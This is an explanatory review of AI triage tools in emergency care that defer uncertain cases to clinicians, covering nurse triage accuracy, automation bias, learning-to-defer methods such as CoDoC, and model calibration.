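# Clinicians' reliance on AI triage systems that defer: calibration and automation bias in emergency care

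## Emergency triage, AI that defers, and what calibrated reliance means

Emergency triage is the sorting of patients by urgency before anyone has fully assessed them. In a hospital, a nurse usually does this within minutes of the patient's arrival; when someone calls an ambulance, a dispatcher does it by telephone. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have trained machine-learning models to estimate from this early information how ill a patient will turn out to be, and some hospitals now show those estimates to triage staff. Some systems are designed to defer, which means that when the model is unsure they give no recommendation and leave the case to the clinician. Machine-learning researchers also call this abstention or selective prediction. A clinician using such a system has to judge when to follow it, when to overrule it, and how to interpret a deferral.

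### What the triage nurse decides

The nurse at the front desk decides who can safely wait. In the United States the usual tool is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of American emergency departments, though other estimates are nearer 70%. The nurse works through four questions in order:

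- A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or an emergency drug? If so, the level is 1.
- B. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- C. How many different kinds of resource will the patient need? All blood and urine tests together count as one kind, a scan as another, a tablet as none. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
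- D. Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

Questions B and C are forecasts. The nurse is guessing at deterioration that has not happened and at tests that nobody has ordered.

The ESI sets no waiting times, but several other scales do. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* describes a national system, adapted from the ESI, whose five categories allow waits of 0, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. Placing a patient one category too low can therefore add an hour or two to the wait.

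Triage is fast. Nurses in *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* took an average of 1.41 minutes per patient, compared with averages of 2.6 to 5.9 minutes in other studies and a recommended two to five minutes. They work from the patient's account, what they can see and feel, vital signs and perhaps some history, because laboratory results and scans come later. In *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018) observed 118 triage interviews and found interruptions in 57% of them. Two-thirds of the time, the nurse stopped the assessment to deal with whoever had come in.

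A dispatcher has even less information. The caller may be a frightened relative, there is normally no measured pulse or blood pressure, and the dispatcher must choose a priority and a type of crew based on a few answers.

Under-triage means ranking a patient as less urgent than the patient's condition warrants, which can delay care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) measured these delays in 5,929 Californian patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, the under-triaged waited 46.1 minutes for a doctor to order the chest scan, compared with 37.2 minutes for the correctly triaged. For the drug that eases pressure on the vessel wall, the figures were 48.3 and 30.7 minutes. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered blood-pressure medication 33 minutes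 later after under-triage. They ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later, a difference that Sax and colleagues concede may not matter clinically. These are associations, and under-triage may not have caused the delays, because a patient who looks well to the triage nurse may also look well to the doctor, who then acts less quickly.

In the third group, patients with a major heart attack, under-triage made no meaningful difference. All 21 hospitals required nurses to obtain a heart tracing quickly, and one was ordered within about five minutes whether or not the patient had been under-triaged. Triage errors therefore do the most harm where there is no other safeguard.

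Over-triage, ranking a patient as more urgent than the condition warrants, takes a bed or a nurse's attention away from other patients and gives it to someone who could have waited. A department that puts too many people in level 2 has in effect stopped sorting them. Level 3, the middle level, already holds 50 to 70% of patients, according to ACEP Now (2023), a trade magazine for emergency physicians.

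### What a triage model adds, and three ways to deliver it

A triage model uses much of the information the nurse has. The models in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) used age and other demographics, vital signs, the main complaint and existing illnesses. Newer ones also use the nurse's free-text note. The output is a probability, for instance that the patient will need intensive care, or a set of probabilities across the five triage levels. Designers then decide what staff will see, and their choices differ a good deal between systems.

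A hypothetical 71-year-old woman walks in on a busy afternoon. She has felt nauseated and exhausted since breakfast but has no chest pain. Her heart rate is 88, she takes 20 breaths a minute and her oxygen saturation is 95%. She is on a beta-blocker, a drug that holds the heart rate down. She is having a heart attack. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that heart attacks can present as fatigue, nausea or weakness, and asks nurses to be alert to this especially in women. A nurse who suspects her heart will correctly choose level 2. A nurse who sees no special risk at question B will count two kinds of resource (blood tests and an ECG), find no vital sign past the threshold, and choose level 3.

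Suppose first that the system makes a recommendation on every case and shows "level 3" beside a patient's name. A nurse who was leaning towards level 3 sees that the system agrees and moves on, but one who was leaning towards level 2 now has to disagree with it to keep to that judgment. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) describes a tool that already advises triage nurses in a working department.

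Under an alert design, the software shows nothing unless the predicted risk passes a threshold. If the model puts a patient's chance of needing critical care at 6% and the hospital has set the alert at 10%, no alert appears. The nurse then has no advice to disagree with, and one who has come to count on the alerts may assume that no alert means clearance.

A system that defers recommends a level for most patients and withholds it for the doubtful ones. In the simplest case, it defers whenever the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. If the model gives 52% to level 3 and 41% to level 2, and the cut-off is 70%, the screen reads "no recommendation, clinician to decide". The nurse loses nothing and may gain a hint that this patient does not fit the usual pattern. A deferral is not in itself a sign of urgency, although it is easily misread as one, and the model's confidence could equally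 be split between levels 4 and 5. If the model had wrongly given 85% to level 3, the screen would have shown "level 3", as in the first design, but a nurse who knows that the system defers when confidence is low would have more reason to believe it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a belief or attitude about how reliable the AI is, while reliance is what a person does with its advice, such as changing a triage level to match it. A nurse who distrusts a system may still accept its triage levels at the end of a twelve-hour shift because overriding them takes time.

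Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Calibrated reliance means following the AI only where it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement. This varies from case to case, so the system's overall accuracy is not enough to decide when to follow it. A system that is right on 85% of all patients might be right on only 60% of elderly people with vague complaints, while an experienced nurse is right on 70% of them. A calibrated nurse would generally follow the system but rely on their own judgement for these patients. To do this, the nurse needs a fair idea of how accurate both they and the system are on similar patients.

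The definition has a weakness in triage because it treats all errors as equally serious. A nurse who keeps the 71-year-old at level 2 against advice that is 60% likely to be right may still be acting sensibly, because missing a heart attack does far more harm than giving up a bed too soon.

Model calibration, unlike calibrated reliance, is a property of the system. It is the match between the confidence a model assigns to its predictions and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Deferral depends heavily on this match, because an overconfident model will exceed the confidence cut-off on cases it should have deferred.

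Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the nurse lowers the invented patient from level 2 to level 3 because the screen shows 3. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the nurse sends the patient back to the waiting room because no alert appeared. It is less obvious whether a deferral can cause errors of its own, but a nurse might read "no recommendation" as "nothing to worry about", which would be a kind of omission error.

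The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happened as cockpit computers took over monitoring from pilots. They used the term for the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. In one of their simulator studies, professional pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning that the other instruments did not support, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been present. In a 1999 laboratory study with students, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a mostly reliable aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while people without an aid missed about 3% of the same events.

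The problem appeared in medicine when software began to mark suspicious areas on mammograms and print interpretations on heart tracings. Mammogram readers tended to overlook cancers that the software had not marked. By 2012, there was enough research on automation bias for Kate Goddard and colleagues to review it, and much of it concerned clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on individual patients. A pilot can check a warning against several independent instruments, while a triage nurse can take another pulse or ask another question, often with other patients waiting.

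### How accurate nurses and models are on their own

Whether a clinician should follow a model depends on how accurate the clinician and the model each are alone. A much-cited baseline for nurses comes from a Swiss study, *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015), in which 69 triage nurses at four hospitals rated 30 written cases from the ESI handbook of the time. Their ratings matched the handbook's answers in 59.6% of cases, were not urgent enough in 26.8% and were too urgent in 13.6%.

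| Correct level | What puts a patient there | Rated correctly | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs lifesaving intervention now | 42.8% | 57.2% | – |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, severe pain or distress | 47.8% | 50.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 | Stable, two or more kinds of resource | 72.7% | 12.6% | 14.7% |
| 4 | Stable, one kind of resource | 70.0% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| 5 | Stable, no resources | 63.2% | – | 36.8% |

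The nurses rated the sickest patients least accurately, yet 78% felt confident or very confident about their ratings. This matters for calibrated reliance because nurses who overrate their own judgement will overrule good advice. Years of experience made no significant difference to accuracy among the Swiss nurses, but *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* found that nurses with more years of triage experience scored better. It therefore remains unclear how much nurses learn from practice alone.

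Jordi and colleagues acknowledge that written cases are an artificial test because there is no patient to look at. Their data also date from 2011 and 2012. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, found a different pattern in 5.3 million real adult visits to the same 21 Californian hospitals. It judged each triage level by what the patient went on to need. By that standard, 32.2% of visits had the wrong level, but only 3.3% were under-triaged; the other 28.9% were over-triaged.

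The gap between 26.8% and 3.3% mostly reflects who was in the sample. Twelve of the 30 Swiss cases belonged in levels 1 and 2, where nurses most often underestimated urgency, while real waiting rooms are full of people who are not very ill. Triage recognised just 66% of the critically ill Californian patients, which is the more telling figure. This standard is harsh because it assumes the nurse could have known on the patient's arrival what emerged hours later. Researchers apply the same standard when they score a model against later outcomes.

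*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent side-by-side comparison of nurses and a model. At six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York, 574 nurses recorded at the end of triage whether they expected each patient to be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, they were right 81.6% of the time, and a model trained on earlier visits was right 85.4% of the time. These figures overstate how well both performed, because about one visit in five ended in admission, judging by the published numbers, so predicting "not admitted" for everybody would have been right about 80% of the time. A more informative measure is the share of admitted patients that each identified, which was 64.8% for the nurses and 70.8% for the model.

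Nover and colleagues then combined the nurse's and the model's judgments by a vote. With the model's cut-off at 50%, the combination was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model alone. These figures don't establish that the nurse adds nothing.

The model's inputs included the ESI level the nurse had just assigned and the text of the nurse's note, so the "model alone" was already using the nurse's judgement. The nurses could answer only yes or no and could not mark the cases they were sure of. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Cameron and colleagues, in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they felt confident. That pattern would make it worthwhile to let nurses overrule the model when they felt confident, but yes-or-no answers alone cannot reveal it. Admission also differs from urgency, since a patient with a broken hip will be admitted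 but can often wait.

Studies usually measure a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. In an October 2026 meta-analysis, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adults in which the outcome was critical care or deterioration, and obtained an AUC of 0.874. The four studies differed widely, and the AUC in a new setting could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92.

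An AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model halved every probability it gave, its AUC would stay the same, but its stated risks would be badly wrong and any cut-off for alerts or deferrals would fall in the wrong place. Readers therefore need calibration figures to judge whether a model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Ashour and El-Banna found that these figures were poorly reported and that there was too little testing at hospitals other than those that supplied the training data. They also projected that, under assumed thresholds, such models might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, though nobody has observed these effects in practice.

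### When the nurse and the model make the same mistake

A second opinion helps most when it is wrong about different patients from the first. If a nurse and a model each miss one in five critically ill patients, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in 25, and at least one will catch each of the others. If they tend to miss the same patients for the same reasons, the rate at which both miss rises towards one in five, and their agreement makes the error seem correct.

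There is now some evidence for a shared error of this kind. In October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team used records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts to pair patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source models which patient should go first. Given neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance.

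The researchers then added a single detail to the record. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, a note that someone often visited the emergency department made a model abandon its correct choice, the patient who went on to deteriorate, up to 9.4% of the time. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect up to 9.5% of the time. Stigmatising wording, such as "17 visits in the past 12 months", was more harmful than alternatives such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points across such pairs. Adding race, language or insurance status produced no consistent harmful shift. In all, the team ran 221,556 comparisons, with 18 kinds of added detail.

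Human triage is also liable to misjudge those patients. The Emergency Nurses Association identifies people with a history of mental illness or substance use, and patients whom staff describe as "difficult", as particularly exposed to bias at triage. If a nurse half believes that a frequent visitor is probably fine and the model also ranks that visitor low, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Often the nurse will also have written the phrase that changed the model's choice. Deferral would help only if the phrase also lowered the model's confidence, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

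It is unknown how often this would happen at a real triage desk. The 9.4% and 9.5% figures are the worst results, and the effect varied widely between models. The models chose between two patients, whereas a triage nurse has to rank a whole waiting room. No nurses took part, so the experiment shows the error only in models, and the evidence that nurses make it too comes from older research on human bias.

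## How a model decides to defer, and what that assumes about the clinician

Software that defers needs a rule for choosing which patients to hand back to the clinician. The simplest rule uses only the model's own confidence. Others also use records of clinicians' past decisions to identify the cases that clinicians handle better than the model. Either way, the designer relies on estimates of how often the model and the clinician will each be right about a given kind of patient, and both estimates can be wrong.

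### Deferring below a confidence threshold

The system defers when the model's confidence, meaning the largest of its probabilities for the five triage levels, is below a threshold, τ (tau). *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast general-purpose decision model, defines two numbers for judging such a rule. Coverage is the share of all cases on which the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers on 800 of 1,000 patients and gets 40 of the 800 wrong has 80% coverage and 5% selective risk. Raising τ usually lowers coverage and is meant to lower selective risk too.

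The classic rule for choosing τ, which goes back to work by C. Chow in 1970, assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a penalty of c to a deferral. A model with confidence p̂ is wrong with probability 1 − p̂, so the average penalty for answering is 1 − p̂. This is lower than the penalty for deferring when p̂ is above 1 − c, so τ is set to 1 − c. If the penalty for a deferral is 0.3 times that for an error, τ is 70%, the cut-off in the earlier example, where the model gave 52% to level 3 and 41% to level 2 and the system deferred.

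A threshold can work well for picking out the cases a model is more likely to get wrong. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tuned a similar rule for a model that looks for animals in wildlife photographs. They looked for the range of scores in which deferring most improved accuracy, with a limit on how often the system could defer. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept, and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

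Chow's rule uses the same penalty for deferring, c, in every case. That amounts to assuming the clinician is equally reliable on all of them, but every triage nurse is more reliable on some cases than others.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, removed this restriction and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does poorly on the unpigmented kind. A confidence rule would pass those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. They also proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs in which the human's expected loss is identical on every example.

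To use this idea, engineers need past cases for which they know what the model could see, what the human decided and what the right answer was. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use such records to train two functions together: a classifier, which picks an answer, and a rejector, which settles whether the classifier or the human decides. The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

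L(h, r) = E{ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · I(r(x) = 0) + ℓₑ(x, y, m) · I(r(x) = 1) }

In a triage system the symbols would mean the following.

- x is the information the model has about a patient, such as age, vital signs and main complaint.
- y is the correct level.
- m is the level the nurse chose.
- h is the classifier, and h(x) is the level it picks.
- r is the rejector. The model answers when r(x) = 0 and defers when r(x) = 1.
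- ℓ is the cost of the classifier's answer, and ℓₑ is the cost of the nurse's, which can include the nurse's time.
- I( ) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not, so each patient adds only the cost of whoever decided.
- E is the average over patients, which makes L the average cost of the classifier and the nurse working as one system.

If all errors count equally and using the nurse's time carries no penalty, the best possible rejector defers whenever the nurse is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about patients with that x. When the classifier's confidence is 52%, the rejector therefore keeps the case if nurses get such patients right 45% of the time, but defers if they get them right 60% of the time.

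Minimising L directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. They add "defer" to the list of answers, as though it were a sixth triage level. In every training case, the loss falls as the model puts more weight on the correct level. In cases that the nurse got right, it also falls as the model puts more weight on "defer". With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, "defer" gets the largest weight only where the nurse is at least as likely to be right as the model. For the patient above, if nurses are right 60% of the time, the weights are 32.5% for level 3, 25.6% for level 2 and 37.5% for "defer", so the system defers. If nurses are right 45% of the time, "defer" gets 31.0% and level 3 gets 35.9%, so the screen shows level 3.

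Training the classifier together with the rejector, which decides when to defer, matters most when the classifier is too simple to do well on every patient. Mozannar and Sontag describe a toy case with two groups, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A classifier that ignores the expert tries to fit both groups and probably fits neither well. A classifier trained with a rejector can ignore the expert's group and fit the other.

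*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which deals with systems that can choose between several experts, points out that training on some earlier surrogate losses is not guaranteed to find an error-free solution, even when the model family contains one.

Triage has one practical advantage here, because hospitals already store the level the nurse chose at each visit. The correct level is harder to determine, because a nurse who chooses level 2 gets the patient seen sooner, which may prevent the deterioration that would have shown level 2 to be right.

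### Adding deferral to a model that already exists

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually cannot retrain it, because of regulation or because the manufacturer keeps the workings private. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) works without retraining the model. It is a small program that uses the existing model's score, without needing the image itself, to either accept the model's answer or send the image to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed CoDoC, mostly at Google and DeepMind, described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), and published a version in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

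1. Run the existing model on a set of past cases. For each one, keep the model's score z (between 0 and 1), the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy.
2. Fix the operating point θ, the score above which the model's answer counts as "disease". Also choose a weight λ between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between finding sick people and not alarming healthy ones.
3. For each value of z, estimate how much better the clinicians did than the model on that weighted measure. Dvijotham and colleagues call this the advantage function.
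4. Defer at every score where the advantage is positive.

The estimate in step 3 can be very noisy because few people in a screening programme have the disease. Many different thresholds may then fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, so that the estimate at each score also draws on cases with similar scores and the advantage function crosses zero at definite points. Smoothing gave better results on new patients when there were few past cases, but made almost no difference when there were many.

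Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. In Britain, two readers usually examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. Compared with that practice, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives, found as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. They also tested it on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, with five commercial models. False positives fell by 5 to 15% for three of the models, but deferral did not help the two strongest.

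The team tested whether a better rule could have helped those two models. They gave the program an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves, and let it defer in up to ten separate score ranges. There was still very little to gain. The two models' scores did not identify cases on which radiologists did better, and in that case no rule that uses only the score can help. The same could happen at triage if the nurse and the model tend to misjudge the same patients.

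The approach has since spread to other kinds of imaging. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a system that grades liver scarring reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7 to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring, a kind of difference that deferral can exploit.

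In CoDoC's tests, the model's answer was final unless the system deferred to a clinician. A triage nurse sees a recommendation and can overrule it, so the same reduction in clinician workload would not automatically follow.

### A worked example

The costs of triage errors are very unequal, and this changes where a system should defer. Suppose a model estimates only whether a patient is urgent, and call its probability p. A missed urgent case costs 10, a false escalation costs 1 and a deferral costs 0.3 in staff time. When the system defers, the clinician misses 20% of urgent cases and wrongly escalates 10% of the others. All of these numbers are invented. The form of the deferral cost, a charge for the expert's mistakes plus a fixed charge for asking, is the one in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). For a patient with probability p,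 the expected costs are:

- let the patient wait: 10p
- escalate: 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p
- defer: 0.3 + (10 × 0.2 × p) + (1 × 0.1 × (1 − p)) = 0.4 + 1.9p

Without a clinician to ask, the system should let the patient wait if 10p is less than 1 − p, which means p is below 1/11 (about 9.1%), and escalate if p is above that.

Deferring has a lower expected loss than waiting when 0.4 + 1.9p < 10p, which is true when p is above about 4.9%. It has a lower expected loss than escalating when 0.4 + 1.9p < 1 − p, which is true when p is below about 20.7%. The system should therefore defer when p is between these two values.

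A plain confidence threshold of 70% would defer at different values of p. With two possible answers, confidence falls below 70% only when p is between 30% and 70%. In that range, escalating the patient has an expected loss of at most 0.7, while deferring has an expected loss of at least 0.97. The threshold would not defer at p = 10%, where the model is 90% confident that the patient can wait but deferring has a clearly lower expected loss than either answer. This is why designers of yes-or-no systems often set two separate thresholds on p, as Madras and colleagues and Bondi and colleagues do.

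The result also depends on how the clinician behaves after a deferral. Suppose the deferral itself makes the clinician less likely to act, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 31%. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured this 11-point rise among hospital clinicians. The expected loss from deferring is now 0.3 + 3.1p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4 + 3p. This is lower than the loss from waiting when 7p > 0.4, or p is above about 5.7%, and lower than the loss from escalating when 4p < 0.6, or p is below 15%.

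| Probability of urgency | Model's cheaper choice | Its cost | Cost of deferring, 20% missed | Cost of deferring, 31% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 5% | Wait | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.55 |
| 9.1% | Either | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 18% | Escalate | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 30% | Escalate | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.30 |

Among 1,000 patients with an 18% risk, 180 are urgent. A designer who expects clinicians to miss 20% of urgent patients will have the system defer on all 1,000, for an expected total loss of 742 instead of the 820 from escalating everyone. If clinicians actually miss 31%, the loss is 940, and they miss about 56 urgent patients instead of 36. The higher miss rate does its damage at the edges of the band, where the expected benefit of deferring was already small. Deferral is still clearly worthwhile in the middle, and the miss rate would have to reach 57% before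 the band disappeared.

The example assumes that the clinician has the same error rates at every p. This assumption favors deferral, because the patients the model is uncertain about may well be harder for the clinician too.

### The clinician in the records

In practice, the clinician's miss rate normally comes from old records. Jabbour and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers collect human decisions and AI predictions separately for the same cases, then calculate what a team would have achieved by taking the AI's answer on some cases and the human's recorded answer on the rest. The calculation is valid only if clinicians who read "no recommendation, clinician to decide" make the same decisions they would have made without the AI.

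The formula for L contains this assumption because m does not depend on r. The nurse's answer is whatever the file contains, whether or not the system defers. Madras and colleagues call the human decision-maker "a fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* defines an expert as "a fixed predictor". According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), research on learning to defer usually models the human's performance explicitly, which is better than ignoring it. But a model fit to old records describes how the human performed under the old conditions.

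Sometimes no records of human decisions are available. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to obtain, so they used partly synthetic data, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated the experts in their chest X-ray experiment. CoDoC's evaluation used real clinicians' opinions, but from stored cases. Dvijotham and colleagues also assumed that the clinician and the AI read each case independently. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore announced CoDoC as a proposal for "a hypothetical medical setting".

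Working this way is defensible because it is cheap, puts no patient at risk and lets researchers compare hundreds of rules on the same data. It may also be realistic in some workflows. If a screening programme puts deferred mammograms in the ordinary pile, and the radiologist doesn't know that software has already analysed them, the radiologist has little reason to read them differently. CoDoC also improved results for each British reader whose opinions were not used to train it, so the method does not seem to need data on the individual clinician.

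Some triage nurses who see a deferral on the screen might take it as a sign of a difficult case and examine the patient more carefully, in which case the old records would understate how well they do. Others might conclude that the software found nothing alarming. The mix of work may change too, since a nurse who only glances at the straightforward patients will spend most of the shift on hard ones. Bondi and colleagues noted in 2021 that most earlier work assumed human behaviour stays the same, and the assumption did not fully hold when Jabbour and colleagues tested it with clinicians.

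Some triage models fail the independence condition even before any deferral. The Mount Sinai model used the nurse's own judgement, so its score already included part of the opinion that the nurse would give after a deferral.

### When confidence misleads the rule

All of these rules use the model's score to estimate how likely the model is to be right. A nurse who works with an overconfident model might learn to discount it, but a fixed threshold does not adjust for the overconfidence.

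A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for each of 900 patients. It is right for 90% of the 600 younger patients and 60% of the 300 older ones, which averages to 80%. If the system defers only when confidence is below 70%, it answers for all 900. If nurses are right for 70% of the older patients, the system should have deferred on those 300, but the overall calibration figure doesn't show this.

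Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for hidden errors of this sort in models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by stated confidence. For their main model, the error was about 2% over all patients, but about 9% among patients without the condition and about 49% among those with it. Letting the model defer on its most uncertain cases often failed to improve its performance on the rest. Its AUC was 0.739 on all cases, but averaged 0.705 across the range of deferral thresholds.

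The 49% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Lechuga López and colleagues calculate it only on patients who have the condition, which would make even a perfectly calibrated model score badly. If 7% of patients with certain findings have a disease, a model that gives each of them a 7% risk is well calibrated, but its prediction is 93 percentage points too low for those who have it. Some of the fall in AUC also comes from extreme thresholds, where nearly all the remaining cases belong to one class.

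The result still points to a problem for triage, where critical illness is also rare. When a condition is rare, few patients get a probability above 50%, so a model's least certain predictions are mostly for the patients it rates as highest risk. Deferral sensibly sends these patients to the clinician. The model keeps the patients it rates as very unlikely to be ill, so deferral does not protect any sick patients among them, whose illness did not show up in the data.

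Lechuga López and colleagues also tried giving rare conditions more weight in training. This reduced calibration error among patients who had them, but the benefit for deferral varied by condition and was rarely statistically significant. They used a single intensive-care dataset and did not test what happens when the patient population changes.

A change in the patient population can move the right threshold even if the model works as before. Suppose a hospital trains a model when 5% of its patients are urgent, and a bad winter raises the share to 10%. If urgent patients look the same as before, the odds of urgency for any given set of findings are now about 2.1 times higher. A patient the model rates as 4% likely to be urgent is now about 8% likely to be. In the worked example, 4% falls below the deferral band, so the system lets the patient wait. The expected loss is 0.81, compared with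 0.55 for deferring.

Local retuning can help with this. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography model at an American screening centre whose patients were not in its training data, and its accuracy fell. After they fitted the deferral rule to cases from that centre, the combined system raised specificity by 3.2 percentage points over the centre's own readers, with sensitivity no worse, and outperformed the model alone. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. An emergency department could do the same, but it would need cases with known outcomes from the new conditions, and the winter might be over before it had collected them.

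A further difficulty is that language models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) reviews recent studies of medical models and attributes this partly to the later stages of training, which raise accuracy but inflate confidence as they teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and one specialised decision model on triage advice for patients. At each of 135 points in 62 cases, the model had to choose between self-care, a non-urgent appointment, urgent care and asking for more information. The models were right 49 to 60% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 to 32 percentage points. More information was necessary at 37 of the points; the best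 model recognised 10 of them, and one model recognised none. The models ran in fast configurations with reasoning off or minimal, so slower configurations might do better.

Small changes to the task had large effects. When You and colleagues asked the specialised model separately whether it had enough information, it identified 36 of the 37 points where information was missing, but it also asked for more at over half of the 98 points where nothing was missing. Rewording that question changed 15 to 17 of its 135 decisions, depending on the answer format. They also set thresholds on one part of the data to limit unnecessary requests to 10% of the points where nothing was missing, but the rate on the test cases was 15 to 16%. On another benchmark, about emergency referral after a complete conversation, the same five models had gaps of only 7 to 14 points. A threshold that suits one triage task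 may therefore be wrong for another.

A model can have a small calibration gap and still be unable to defer usefully. A study by You and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the patient and always gave the same probabilities, based on how common each answer was. Its gap was the smallest of all, at under one percentage point, but because its confidence was identical for every patient, no threshold could have separated its good answers from its bad ones.

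Designers can also give a model an explicit "I don't know" option, either instead of a threshold or alongside one. This works only if the model uses the option when it should. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models marked answers to clinical questions and could abstain. The physicians abstained more often on harder questions, while the two models that agreed most closely with them never abstained.

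Tang and Chen trained a medical image model to output probabilities over a fixed list of decisions instead of writing its answer as text. This cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten compared with a text-writing version of the same model, with similar accuracy on most tasks. The tasks included classifying tissue and counting blood cells, and Tang and Chen do not present the results as evidence that the model is ready for clinical use.

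## How calibrated reliance can be measured

To tell whether a nurse relies on an AI in a calibrated way, a researcher needs four facts about each patient: the triage level the nurse would have chosen alone, the level the AI recommended, the level the nurse finally recorded, and the correct level. Many studies collect only some of these, so they can measure how much clinicians use a system but not whether clinicians follow it in the right cases.

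### Why trust scores and agreement rates fall short

The cheapest method is a questionnaire on how far people trust the system, but the answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between questionnaire scores and the tendency to follow the AI's advice was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even with a perfect correlation, the scores would only show who follows the AI most often, and those people may follow it even when it is wrong.

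The agreement rate measures behaviour, but it includes cases in which the nurse would have chosen the same level anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also uses the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which a person switched to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a related measure, the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the AI's answer. A nurse who starts at level 4, sees a recommendation of level 2 and settles on level 3 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. None of these measures depends on whether the AI was right.

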